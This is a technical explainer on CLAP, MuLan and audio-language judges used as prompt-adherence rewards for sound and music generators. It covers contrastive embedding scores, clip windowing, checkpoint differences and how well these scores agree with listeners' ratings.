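# CLAP, MuLan and Audio-Language Model Judges as Rewards for Sound and Music Generation

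## Prompt-adherence rewards and how CLAP and MuLan compute them

A text-to-audio generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a clip of sound or music. Prompt adherence is how fully the clip contains what the prompt asks for. Human listeners can judge this, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often compute a score from the prompt and the clip instead. Some then train the generator to raise that score, which is then called a reward. The best-known rewards come from embedding models, chiefly CLAP for sounds of every kind and MuLan for music. These models turn text and audio into vectors, and the reward is based on how closely the vectors align. Other rewards come from language models that take audio as input and answer in text.

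A clip generated from the prompt "a dog barks, then a car starts" can fail to match it in at least four ways. The car may be missing, or it may start before the dog barks. Both sounds may come in the right order but with a man shouting over them. Or the sounds may have the wrong character, so that the dog whines instead of barking or the car drives past instead of starting. The shouting is a debatable case, because it is a failure only if one reads the prompt as a complete list of sounds.

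None of these failures depends on how good the clip sounds. A hissing phone recording of a bark and an ignition follows the prompt better than a studio-quality recording of the bark alone. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) scored adherence and acoustic quality separately when they fine-tuned Google's music generator MusicLM. They used MuLan to score adherence. For acoustic quality, they trained a separate model on ratings from 1 to 5 by listeners who were told to judge only the acoustics.

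### Where the score enters

Generators come in two main designs. An autoregressive generator such as MusicLM represents audio as a sequence of discrete codes and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words. A diffusion generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a diffusion music model that uses 40 steps. Both designs involve random sampling, so the same prompt yields a different clip on every run, and every use of a reward relies on some of those clips fitting the prompt better than others.

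Suppose four clips for the dog-and-car prompt score 0.41, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.28. Best-of-N selection, with N equal to 4, keeps the 0.41 clip and discards the others. This leaves the generator unchanged, but it has to generate four clips for each one the user gets.

The same four numbers can also supply a preference pair: the 0.41 clip marked as better, the 0.28 clip as worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator on many such pairs, making the better clip more likely and the worse one less likely, each relative to a frozen copy of the original generator. A diffusion model offers no direct way to read off how likely a clip is, so the variant that Bai and colleagues describe substitutes denoising accuracy. It adds noise to a clip $x_0$ to get $x_t$, lets both the network in training, $f_\theta$, and the frozen copy, $f_{\text{ref}}$, clean it up, and compares their errors:

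$$A(x_0) = \lVert x_0 - f_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\rVert^2 - \lVert x_0 - f_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2$$

$A$ is positive when the network being trained restores the clip more accurately than the frozen copy does. Training widens the gap between $A$ for the better clip and $A$ for the worse one. The scores are used only to decide which clip is better, so a pair scored 0.41 and 0.40 influences training as much as one scored 0.41 and 0.10, unless the developer discards pairs with close scores.

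In online reinforcement learning, the generator produces clips, the reward scores them, and an update makes high-scoring clips more likely in the next round. Cideron and colleagues trained a generator this way for 20,000 steps, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores several clips per prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. The size of the score differences can matter in online reinforcement learning, unlike in best-of-N selection or DPO.

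Fine-tuning on such a score requires captions but no recordings, which makes the training data easier to collect. Cideron and colleagues used only captions at this stage, as did Bai and colleagues when they trained on the CLAP score. Because the reward is then the only source of new information about whether a sound fits its prompt, training cannot correct errors that the reward does not detect.

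### Two encoders and one loss

CLAP stands for contrastive language-audio pretraining. *CLAP* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022), from Microsoft, introduced the name and adapted the method from CLIP, OpenAI's model for images and text. *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the other widely used version, LAION-CLAP, built with the open-data organisation LAION. *MuLan* (Huang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), from Google, applied the same idea to music.

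An embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that a network computes from its input in such a way that similar inputs get similar vectors. These models have two encoders. The audio encoder takes a log-mel spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy each frequency band holds at each moment. The text encoder takes the caption. A small projection layer after each encoder brings the two outputs to the same length, giving an audio vector $\mathbf{a}$ and a text vector $\mathbf{t}$. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

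$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The CLAP and MuLan scores both use this formula and differ only in their encoders.

Training works on batches of $N$ matching pairs of clip and caption. Nobody has to write examples of mismatches, because each clip paired with the other $N-1$ captions in the batch serves as one. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between clip $i$ and caption $j$. The symmetric contrastive loss is

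$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of clip $i$'s own caption among all captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of caption $i$'s own clip among all clips. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. At $\tau = 0.1$, a candidate whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable, and at $\tau = 0.05$ it is 7.4 times as probable. The models learn $\tau$ along with their other parameters.

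Here is a batch of three, with invented similarities and $\tau = 0.1$.

| | "a dog barks, then a car starts" | "rain falls on a tin roof" | "a dog barks beside a road" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 (dog, then car) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Clip 2 (rain) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Clip 3 (dog by a road) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Dividing the top row by 0.1 gives 5, 1 and 4, and exponentiating gives 148.4, 2.7 and 54.6, which add up to 205.7. The correct caption's share is 148.4/205.7, or 0.72, and its negative logarithm is 0.33. The other two rows give 0.05 and 0.49, so the average over rows is 0.29. The same calculation down each column gives 0.21, 0.05 and 0.72, which average 0.33. The loss is the mean of the two averages, about 0.31.

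The largest penalty, 0.72, comes from the caption about the dog beside a road, which is just as similar to clip 1 as to its own clip. Training will push clip 1 away from that caption, even though the caption is largely true of it, because the loss treats every caption except the clip's own as a mismatch. The mismatches also come only from the same batch. A random batch will seldom contain both "a dog barks, then a car starts" and "a car starts, then a dog barks", so the loss does little to train the model to tell them apart.

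The published formulas for the loss do not quite agree, which matters to anyone re-implementing it. Wu and colleagues omit the leading minus sign, and *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) restores it. Elizalde and colleagues write the temperature as a multiplier and start it at 0.007, which, taken literally, would shrink all the similarities to nearly zero. They also cap the scaled values at 100, which makes little sense unless the multiplier actually used is large, so the code probably multiplies by the inverse.

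Huang and colleagues use a different loss for MuLan. They leave the matching pair out of the denominator and put both directions into a single fraction. On the batch above, the first pair contributes −log(148.4/92.1), or −0.48. The three pairs sum to −2.29, and a negative loss is normal for MuLan.

### Getting a whole clip into one vector

The encoders work on short windows, so clips of other lengths have to be adapted. Wu and colleagues use a 10-second window. They repeat a shorter clip and fill the remainder with silence, so 3 seconds of barking becomes 9 seconds of barking and 1 of silence. For longer clips, the basic version of their model trains on a random 10-second excerpt. A second version, which uses what they call feature fusion, compresses the whole clip into a coarse 10-second overview, takes a random excerpt from each of the beginning, middle and end, and merges all four inputs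 inside the encoder. Microsoft's models train on random excerpts of 5 seconds (2022) or 7 seconds (2023). MuLan takes 10 seconds of audio, and its main audio encoder averages over time and frequency just before the final layer.

These details determine what the reward can measure. If the dog barks at second 2 of a 20-second clip and the car starts at second 17, no 10-second excerpt contains both, so each excerpt matches at most half the prompt. A clip with both events in its first five seconds will probably score higher, though it follows the prompt no better. Random excerpts can also give the same clip a different score on a second run.

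There are two common ways to combine windows, and they give different numbers. Huang and colleagues cut the 29-second clips of a music-tagging benchmark into three segments, average the three vectors and compute one cosine. Cideron and colleagues compute a cosine for each of three segments and average those. If every segment vector has length 1, the relation between the two is simple:

$$\cos(\bar{\mathbf{a}},\mathbf{t}) = \frac{\text{average of the segment cosines}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{a}}\rVert}$$

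where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average vector. Its length is 1 if all segments are identical and shrinks as they diverge. Three segments with cosines of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 average to 0.30, but if the average vector has length 0.8, the cosine computed from it is 0.375. So averaging vectors first flatters clips that change a lot from segment to segment, provided that the cosines are positive.

Bai and colleagues compared the two orders of operation in a predictor of listeners' aesthetic ratings that runs on CLAP's audio embeddings. The predictor ranked clips for the same prompt noticeably better when it rated each excerpt and averaged the ratings than when it averaged the embeddings first. The ratings of nine excerpts from a single piece had a typical standard deviation of 0.238, against 0.755 across the whole dataset, so the choice of excerpt can substantially affect a piece's rating. The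 advantage of averaging ratings plausibly carries over to the CLAP score itself, but they did not test this.

### LAION-CLAP, Microsoft CLAP and MuLan compared

Elizalde, Deshmukh and Wang (2023) replaced both encoders in Microsoft's original CLAP and enlarged the training set about 36-fold (*Natural Language Supervision for General-Purpose Audio Representations*), so the two Microsoft versions need separate columns.

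| | Microsoft CLAP (2022) | Microsoft CLAP (2023) | LAION-CLAP | MuLan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 128,010 pairs | 4.6 million pairs | 633,526 pairs; 2.5 million with all added datasets | 44 million music clips, often with several texts each |
| Audio encoder | CNN14 | HTSAT-22 | HTSAT | ResNet-50 or AST |
| Text encoder | BERT | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | BERT |
| Training window | 5 seconds | 7 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
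| Vector length | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 | 128 |

CNN14 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the spectrogram. HTSAT and AST apply the transformer, the architecture behind language models, to patches of the spectrogram. HTSAT-22 is Microsoft's retraining of HTSAT on 22 audio tasks. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are text models already trained on large amounts of writing.

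The models differ more in their training texts than in their architectures. The 2022 Microsoft model was trained on four collections of everyday sounds, and the 2023 version added music, sound effects and emotional speech. Wu and colleagues gathered 633,526 pairs, about 4,325 hours of audio, from eight public sources, then added AudioSet, which has 1.9 million clips with labels but no captions. They turned the labels into captions either with the template "The sound of label-1, label-2, ..., and label-n" or with T5, a language model that writes a sentence containing them. About three quarters of the enlarged set therefore derives from lists of labels, which record which sounds occur but not their order.

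MuLan uses many more texts, and they describe the audio much more loosely. Huang and colleagues started from 50 million internet music videos, took 30 seconds of soundtrack from each and discarded clips that were less than half music. For text they used titles and tags, descriptions and comments, and the names of 171 million playlists. Much of this text doesn't describe the music, so they trained a filter on 700 hand-labelled sentences, which cut the descriptions and comments from 30.7 billion tokens (word pieces) to 0.2 billion. The remaining text reflects how people talk about music online, in phrases like "Latin workout" or "Salsa for broken hearts". That should suit a prompt about mood or genre better than one that asks for a piano to enter after eight bars.

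The models' input formats also prevent them from scoring some parts of a prompt. LAION-CLAP's training audio is mono, so its score cannot measure whether a car passes from left to right. Both Microsoft models use only frequencies between 50 and 8,000 Hz, so hiss or cymbal shimmer above that range cannot affect the score. The 2022 Microsoft model cuts captions at 100 characters, and LAION-CLAP cuts them at 77 tokens. The 30-character dog-and-car prompt fits within both limits, but a paragraph-long music prompt may lose its second half.

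Wu and colleagues released the LAION-CLAP model and its dataset. Bai and colleagues used the LAION-CLAP checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) that specialises in music as a reward. Microsoft has its CLAP code on GitHub. Google published the MuLan method but not the weights, so outsiders cannot compute the MuLan score that Google's papers report.

The closest open substitute for Google's MuLan is Tencent's MuQ-MuLan. *MuQ* (2025) describes it as a contrastively trained music-text embedding and reports the best result to that date on MagnaTagATune, a music-tagging benchmark, without training on the benchmark's labels. The official repository, Tencent AI Lab's *MuQ & MuQ-MuLan*, lists support for English and Chinese text. The weights are free to download from OpenMuQ's *MuQ-MuLan-large*, but the licence rules out commercial use. Despite its name, MuQ-MuLan was trained separately from Google's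 MuLan, so its scores can't be used to infer what Google's model would have returned. In *AllMusicCaps*, Alonso-Jiménez, Lizarraga-Seijas and colleagues offer another family of open music models, trained with captions they derived from professional album reviews.

*MusicLM* (2023) describes a generator that receives its text prompt through a frozen copy of MuLan. When Cideron and colleagues used the MuLan score to fine-tune MusicLM, the same embedding model therefore both encoded the prompt and scored the output. If MuLan's text encoder gives nearly the same vector to two prompts that differ in some detail, the generator can hardly distinguish them, and the reward will not penalize it for getting that detail wrong.

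### Reading the number

Training rewards a model for scoring matching pairs above mismatched ones, by a margin measured in units of $\tau$, but it does not fix the overall level or spread of the scores. A cosine of 0.4 therefore does not mean a 40 per cent match. In the batch of three, adding 0.2 to all nine similarities multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in each fraction, so the loss stays at 0.31. Halving all the similarities and the temperature together also leaves the loss unchanged.

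A CLAP score of 0.35 from one checkpoint cannot be compared with a 0.30 from another, even when the architecture is identical. Wu and colleagues trained the same pair of encoders on different data and tested how often a caption retrieves its own clip as the top result. Adding their large collection to two small captioned datasets, AudioCaps and Clotho, lowered that rate from 36.7 to 32.7 per cent on AudioCaps and raised it from 12.0 to 15.6 per cent on Clotho. The two checkpoints rank the same clips differently, so no conversion factor would make their scores comparable. A reported CLAP score should therefore be accompanied by the name of the checkpoint, and preferably by how long clips were handled.

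The wording of the text also affects the scores. When Elizalde and colleagues tested recognition of 50 kinds of everyday sound, changing the text from "i can hear [class label]" to "this is a sound of [class label]" raised accuracy from 78.6 to 82.6 per cent with the same model and audio. Comparisons are safest between clips for one prompt under one checkpoint, and best-of-N selection and preference pairs require only these comparisons. Averages over a fixed set of prompts are also usable, though small changes are hard to interpret. When Bai and colleagues trained their music generator on the CLAP score, the mean score rose only from 0.300 to 0.317, yet the trained generator scored higher than the original on 60.1 per cent of 2,185 prompts.

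The same run leaves some doubt about what improved. A separate predictor of aesthetic appeal, which never receives the prompt, scored the trained generator's clips higher 68.7 per cent of the time, a larger win than on the CLAP score itself. This is probably partly because the CLAP score rewards pleasant sound as well as adherence, and partly because the aesthetics predictor also uses CLAP's audio encoder. Separately, Takano and colleagues found low agreement between the CLAP score and what listeners hear.

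A developer who adds rewards together has to account for their scales. Cideron and colleagues combined the MuLan score, which runs from −1 to 1, with a quality score from 1 to 5, and got the best results in preliminary trials when they mapped the quality score to the range from 0 to 1. Even then, a score's nominal range is a poor guide to its influence on the sum, which depends on how much the score varies in practice. If one score varies between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.1 and 0.9, the second will dominate.

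Some papers also set negative cosines to zero. Takano and colleagues do so to compare the score with listeners' ratings, citing the precedent of CLIPScore, the equivalent measure for images. Bai and colleagues also clip negative scores, while Cideron and colleagues keep the full range. Clipping leaves positive scores unchanged but removes all differences between negative ones. Samples scoring −0.05 and −0.20 both become 0, so best-of-N selection can't rank them, and a GRPO group made up entirely of such samples provides no training signal. Clipping also raises averages that include negative scores. For example, the mean of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 rises from 0.10 to 0.17. Typical scores are around 0.3, so clipping will seldom matter, but it can on hard prompts, where training benefits most from distinguishing between poor samples.

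### Models that answer in text

An audio-language model takes audio as input and returns text, whereas CLAP returns a vector. The 2023 captioning system by Elizalde and colleagues shows the basic construction. An audio encoder processes the clip, a mapper network converts the result into input for a language model, and the language model, GPT-2 in their case, writes a description. They trained only the mapper. Larger models of this kind can take a question along with the clip, such as "Does a car start after the dog barks?", and a developer can turn the answer into a score. An audio-language model used this way is called a judge. A developer can ask a judge a separate question about each of the four failures, which a single cosine does not allow, but a judge needs more computation per clip and its reward depends on the wording of the question. Papers abbreviate "audio-language model" as LALM,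 ALLM or ALM. The usage is not settled, and Elizalde and colleagues also apply the term to contrastive models like CLAP, so it is worth checking whether a paper's model returns a vector or text.

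## Comparing similarity scores with listeners' ratings

CLAP scores can replace listeners' ratings only if the two roughly agree. To check this, researchers generate clips, ask listeners to rate how well each one matches its prompt, compute CLAP scores for the same clips and compare the two rankings.

Most papers report Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$. It replaces the ratings of $n$ clips with their ranks, does the same for the scores, and takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each clip. If there are no ties,

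$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means identical orderings, −1 means reversed ones, and values near 0 mean the orderings are nearly unrelated. Ranks suit CLAP because the level and spread of its cosines are arbitrary. Kendall's coefficient, the other common choice, is the share of clip pairs that both orderings rank the same way minus the share on which they disagree. It tends to be lower than Spearman's on the same data, so a Kendall figure from one paper cannot be compared directly with a Spearman figure from another.

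### Three collections of ratings

Much of the evidence for general sound comes from three collections of listeners' judgments, all of which draw on AudioCaps, a dataset of YouTube clips with written captions. *RELATE* (Kanamori, Okamoto et al., 2025) presents ratings collected specifically to test measures of relevance. *PAM* (Deshmukh, Alharthi et al., 2024) includes relevance ratings gathered while validating a metric of audio quality. *BATON* (Liao, Han et al., 2024) uses labels collected to train a generator.

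| | RELATE | PAM | BATON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | AudioCaps captions, half with a word such as "before" or "then" | 100 AudioCaps captions | 962 captions that GPT-4 wrote from AudioCaps sound labels |
| Generators | AudioLDM, AudioLDM 2, Tango, Tango 2 (two per prompt), plus the original recording | AudioLDM, AudioLDM 2, AudioGen, MelDiffusion, plus the original recording | Tango only, five clips per prompt |
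| Clips rated | 2,862 for training, 2,598 for testing | 500 | 2,763 |
| Question | How well does the clip match the text? | How well does the clip match the text? | Two-event prompts: are both events there? Three-event prompts: is the order right? |
| Scale | 0 to 10 | 1 to 5 | Aligned, not aligned or skip |
| Ratings per clip | 3 to 3.5 on average | 10 before screening | Not stated |
| Screening | Mismatched anchor clips | Constant or hurried answers | None described |

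The anchors in RELATE are captions paired with clips of other sounds, which an attentive listener should rate close to 0. Kanamori and colleagues dropped listeners from the training set if their anchor ratings averaged 2 or more, and used a stricter limit of 1 for the test set. Deshmukh and colleagues excluded participants who kept giving identical scores or who took less than 10 seconds. These rules remove people who click through without listening, but someone who answers slowly and at random would pass.

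Participants in the PAM test rated each clip's quality and then immediately rated its relevance, so noise such as hiss may have lowered the relevance ratings too. Kanamori and colleagues avoided this by collecting relevance ratings in a separate experiment. They also had listeners rate event inclusion and event order on separate scales, but the comparisons with CLAP below use the overall rating.

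BATON's annotators accepted 56.1 per cent of the two-event clips and 37.8 per cent of the three-event clips. A yes-or-no label suits a question like "is the car there?", but it doesn't distinguish a clip with one event out of place from a clip with everything in the wrong order.

### How closely CLAP follows the listeners

Takano and colleagues computed CLAP scores for 2,405 test pairs from RELATE. The Spearman correlation between these scores and listeners' ratings was 0.280 for LAION-CLAP and 0.278 for Microsoft CLAP. These correlations are weak for a metric that many papers use in place of a listening test.

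The agreement also depended on which generator made the clips. For LAION-CLAP it was 0.332 on AudioLDM 2 and 0.288 on AudioLDM, but only 0.178 on Tango and 0.144 on Tango 2. On the original recordings it was 0.201. One likely reason is that Tango's clips match their prompts better. Liao and colleagues had 40 people rate faithfulness to two-event prompts on a five-point scale, and Tango averaged 3.70, against 3.34 for AudioLDM 2 and 2.95 for AudioLDM. When most clips match their prompts fairly well, ranking them depends on finer differences. Takano and colleagues' split by rating is consistent with this, with a correlation of 0.205 among pairs that listeners rated 5 or lower and 0.162 among those rated above 5. But narrowing the range of ratings lowers any correlation, so the split does not show that CLAP is especially bad at scoring good clips.

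The fall in agreement is a problem for developers whatever its cause. A correlation measured on an older generator may overstate how well the score matches listeners' ratings of a newer one, and successful training pushes a generator's clips towards the range where scores and ratings agree least.

Across all the generated clips, the correlation was 0.338, higher than for any single generator. The pooled correlation probably also reflects how well the score separates good generators from bad ones, which doesn't help when choosing among clips from one generator.

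In *AQAScore*, Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026) used the same dataset to test five LAION-CLAP checkpoints as baselines for a judge, and all five did better than Takano and colleagues' 0.280.

| Spearman correlation on RELATE | Test pairs | LAION-CLAP | Microsoft CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanamori and colleagues | 1,311 | 0.351 | 0.181 |
| Takano and colleagues | 2,405 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Kuan and colleagues | Test split, size not stated | 0.351 to 0.432 | Not tested |

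On PAM, the same five checkpoints reached 0.377 to 0.477.

Changing the checkpoint moved the correlation by 0.08 in Kuan and colleagues' test, with the ratings held constant. The other two papers don't specify which LAION checkpoint they used. But the lowest correlation among the five checkpoints was 0.351, so the choice of checkpoint explains Takano and colleagues' 0.280 only if they used one outside that group.

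Differences in how listeners were screened could account for some of the rest. Takano and colleagues kept listeners with average anchor scores of up to 2, while the published test set excludes anyone at 1 or above. The looser filter may have kept more careless raters, who lower the correlation. But it should also have left more pairs, and Takano and colleagues had only 2,405, compared with the 2,598 that Kanamori and colleagues list. The two groups' data must also differ in some way that neither paper describes.

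Averaging is another possible explanation, because single ratings are noisy. *SPO-CLAPScore* (Takano and Yoshida, 2026) gives an example from XACLE, a contest for automatic measures of audio-text match, in which four listeners rated one clip 0, 8, 9 and 10. The average is 6.75, a score none of them gave. If a similarity score correlates at 0.50 with true adherence and half the variance in a single rating is noise, the measured correlation will be about 0.35 with single ratings, 0.45 with averages of four and 0.48 with averages of ten. Averaging may partly explain why the PAM figures, with ten raters per clip, are mostly higher. It probably does not explain the gap on RELATE, because Takano and colleagues report about four listeners per pair and appear to have averaged their ratings, as Kuan and colleagues did.

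Takano and colleagues set negative cosine similarities to zero, a step that Kuan and colleagues' formula leaves out. This step had little effect unless many audio clips scored below zero.

The Microsoft column is the hardest to explain. From Kanamori and colleagues' test to Takano and colleagues', LAION-CLAP's figure drops by 0.07 while Microsoft CLAP's rises by 0.10. Noisier ratings would have lowered both. Sampling error is roughly 0.02 to 0.03 on each figure, enough to make the size of the shifts uncertain but probably not to produce both. A difference in checkpoints or audio processing seems more likely, but none of the three papers varies one factor while holding the others fixed. A developer who needs the figure for a particular checkpoint will have to compute it, and can use RELATE, which is openly available.

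### Ranking clips for one prompt

All these correlations pool clips from many prompts, but best-of-N selection, preference pairs and GRPO compare clips for the same prompt. A score can correlate strongly with listeners' ratings across the pooled clips and not at all among clips for the same prompt, as this invented example shows.

| Prompt | Listeners' ratings of three clips | Scores of the same clips |
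|---|---|---|
| "a dog barks" | 9, 8, 7 | 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 |
| "a dog barks, then a car starts" | 4, 3, 2 | 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 |

Over all six clips, the Spearman correlation is 0.54, higher than any CLAP result above, but only because the scores and ratings are both lower for the second, harder prompt. Within each prompt the correlation is −1, so best-of-3 selection would pick the worst clip both times.

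Kanamori and colleagues found that listeners' ratings fall as captions get longer and are lower for captions with words such as "before" and "after". A score equal to the negative of the prompt's word count would therefore show some agreement with listeners when ratings are pooled across prompts, but it would be useless for choosing between two clips for the same prompt because both would get the same score.

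Kuan and colleagues more directly tested the comparison that matters for training. They paired clips for the same prompt and counted how often CLAP gave the better clip the higher score, which guessing would do half the time. The RELATE pairs had ratings more than two points apart, and each BATON pair had one accepted clip and one rejected clip. In the table, "630k" stands for LAION's own collection of about 630,000 audio-text pairs, and the first column repeats the pooled correlation.

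| LAION-CLAP training data | RELATE, pooled correlation | RELATE pairs correct | BATON pairs correct, two events | BATON pairs correct, three events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 630k | 0.432 | 71.0% | 69.0% | 61.9% |
| 630k, AudioSet | 0.420 | 75.2% | 64.6% | 57.5% |
| 630k, music, AudioSet | 0.364 | 76.0% | 65.8% | 60.0% |
| 630k, music, speech, AudioSet | 0.355 | 69.8% | 64.7% | 58.0% |
| 630k, music, speech | 0.351 | 71.0% | 66.2% | 56.8% |

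The checkpoint with the best pooled correlation on RELATE gets 71.0 per cent of the RELATE pairs right, while the checkpoint with the third-best correlation gets 76.0. The percentages are multiples of 1/420, which suggests about 420 pairs and a standard error of around two points, so the exact order of the checkpoints is uncertain. Still, pooled correlation is clearly a poor guide for choosing a reward checkpoint.

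The RELATE pairs are also easier than those a developer will need to compare. Kuan and colleagues left out pairs with close ratings, and the clips in each pair come from different generators, whereas best-of-N selection compares several clips from one generator. BATON is closer to best-of-N selection because Tango made every clip. On its three-event prompts, where annotators judged order, CLAP got only 57 to 62 per cent of pairs right. If a developer labelled such pairs with CLAP and used them for DPO, around four in ten would train the generator towards the clip that people had rejected. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several clips should lower that error rate somewhat.

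BATON also shows that pooling clips from different prompts can make a score look worse than it is. Kuan and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen accepted clip outscores a randomly chosen rejected one, whatever their prompts. For two-event prompts the AUC was 0.53 to 0.58, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, although the same checkpoints ranked 65 to 69 per cent of same-prompt pairs correctly. The most likely reason is that some prompts get higher cosines than others regardless of the clip, and comparing clips for one prompt removes that difference. For three-event prompts the AUC was 0.54 to 0.63, and neither kind of comparison gave consistently better results.

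To validate a score for training, a developer should generate several clips per prompt with the generator to be trained, have the same listeners rate all the clips for a prompt, mix in mismatched anchors, and compute the agreement separately for each prompt before averaging. XACLE's training and validation data meet some of these conditions. Every prompt has three clips, and Takano and Yoshida note that each listener rated all three, so a listener who rates everything harshly does not distort the ranking.

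### What a correlation buys in best-of-N selection

An idealised model gives a sense of how much a weak correlation is worth. Among clips for one prompt, let true adherence $T$ and the score $S$ both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation $r$ between them. Then

$$T = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise that has nothing to do with the score. Choosing the highest of $N$ scores selects a large $S$ but leaves the noise at zero on average, so the expected adherence of the chosen clip is $r$ times the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws. For eight clips that maximum is about 1.42.

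| Clips generated | Expected maximum | Gain at $r = 0.28$ | Gain at $r = 0.56$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

The gains are in standard deviations of true adherence. If the standard deviation among clips for a prompt is 2 points on a ten-point scale, choosing the best of eight improves the result by 0.8 points at a correlation of 0.28 and by 1.6 points at 0.56. Kuan and colleagues' best judge reached about 0.56 on RELATE. A better score helps more than extra computation here, since choosing the best of four clips at 0.56 gains more than choosing the best of sixteen at 0.28. At the correlation of 0.144 that Takano and colleagues measured on Tango 2, choosing the best of eight gains only 0.20 standard deviations.

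Under the same model, a score with correlation $r$ orders a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$ of pairs correctly, which is 59 per cent at $r = 0.28$ and 69 per cent at $r = 0.56$. CLAP's 70 to 76 per cent on RELATE pairs is not directly comparable with these figures, because Kuan and colleagues left out close pairs, which the formula includes.

These gains are rough estimates. The model should use the correlation within a prompt, but the published correlations are pooled across prompts, and the within-prompt value could be higher or lower. The model also assumes that the relation between score and adherence is equally strong across the score range. Selection depends on the very top of that range, where a few clips may score well for reasons other than adherence.

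### Teaching a score from ratings

If CLAP agrees poorly with listeners, one remedy is to train it on their ratings. Takano and colleagues did this with LAION-CLAP and called the result Human-CLAP. They divided each rating by 10 to get a target $a_i$ between 0 and 1, and fine-tuned the model on 1,925 rated pairs, with 458 more for validation. Their best version minimises

$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{wSCE}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert a_i - y_i\rvert$$

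where $y_i$ is the cosine with negative values set to zero. $L_{\text{wSCE}}$ is CLAP's usual contrastive loss with each pair's contribution multiplied by $a_i$.

For a clip that listeners rated 3 and whose cosine is 0.45, the contrastive term still pulls clip and caption together, but at 0.3 of its usual strength. The absolute-error term pulls the cosine down towards 0.3 and has ten times the weight. Weighting the contrastive term can only reduce the influence of poorly matched pairs. With that weighted term alone, the correlation rose from 0.280 to 0.383. It reached 0.453 with the absolute-error term alone and 0.457 with both. Takano and colleagues kept the contrastive term because, without it, the model had trouble giving low scores to clips that listeners had rated near 0.

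Unlike ordinary CLAP scores, scores from a model fine-tuned this way can be read as estimated ratings, so a cosine of 0.4 estimates a rating of 4 out of 10. These estimates are rough. The version that correlated best with listeners' ratings had a mean squared error of 0.057, which is a root-mean-square error of about 2.4 points on the ten-point scale. Agreement with listeners improved for every generator but still varied, from 0.589 on AudioLDM to 0.310 on Tango 2.

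Kanamori and colleagues instead built a predictor from two pretrained encoders, BYOL-A for audio and RoBERTa for text. A recurrent network takes their outputs, along with a vector that represents the individual listener, and outputs a rating. The loss combines squared error with a term that compares the predicted difference between two clips with the actual one, and it gives extra weight to ratings that are rare in the data. They trained the predictor on 9,963 individual ratings of 2,862 pairs. It reached 0.383 on 1,311 test pairs, compared with 0.351 for LAION-CLAP, a gain about the size of the sampling error.

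The predictor's 0.383 and Human-CLAP's 0.457 come from different test pairs, and plain LAION-CLAP scored differently on each set, so it is fairer to compare their gains over LAION-CLAP, which are 0.03 and 0.18. Human-CLAP plausibly gained more because it started from LAION-CLAP, which already connected words with sounds. BYOL-A learned from audio alone, so the predictor had to learn the connection from fewer than 3,000 pairs.

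Results from XACLE are consistent with this. The contest supplied 7,500 rated pairs for training, and its official baseline, modelled on the RELATE predictor, reached 0.334 on the test set. Takano and Yoshida fine-tuned a newer CLAP-style model, M2D-CLAP, and reached 0.614 with an ensemble. They converted each listener's ratings to distances from that listener's average, so that harsh and generous raters count alike. They also dropped listeners whose ratings too often differed from everyone else's by more than five points, which removed 2 per cent of the training ratings and barely changed the rank correlation. Tsutsumi, Tanaka and Shiota (2026), in *The TMU System for the XACLE Challenge*, applied the Human-CLAP method to M2D-CLAP and reached 0.602 on the validation set. Neither team reports how M2D-CLAP performs before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from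 the ratings and how much from the stronger model.

A predictor can also improve its correlation by learning patterns in ratings that have little to do with adherence. On clips with music, Kanamori and colleagues' predictor reached a correlation of 0.599, compared with 0.186 for LAION-CLAP, and they suggest that it had learned listeners' tendency to recognise music easily and rate it highly. If so, a generator trained on this predictor might learn to add music even when the prompt doesn't ask for any.

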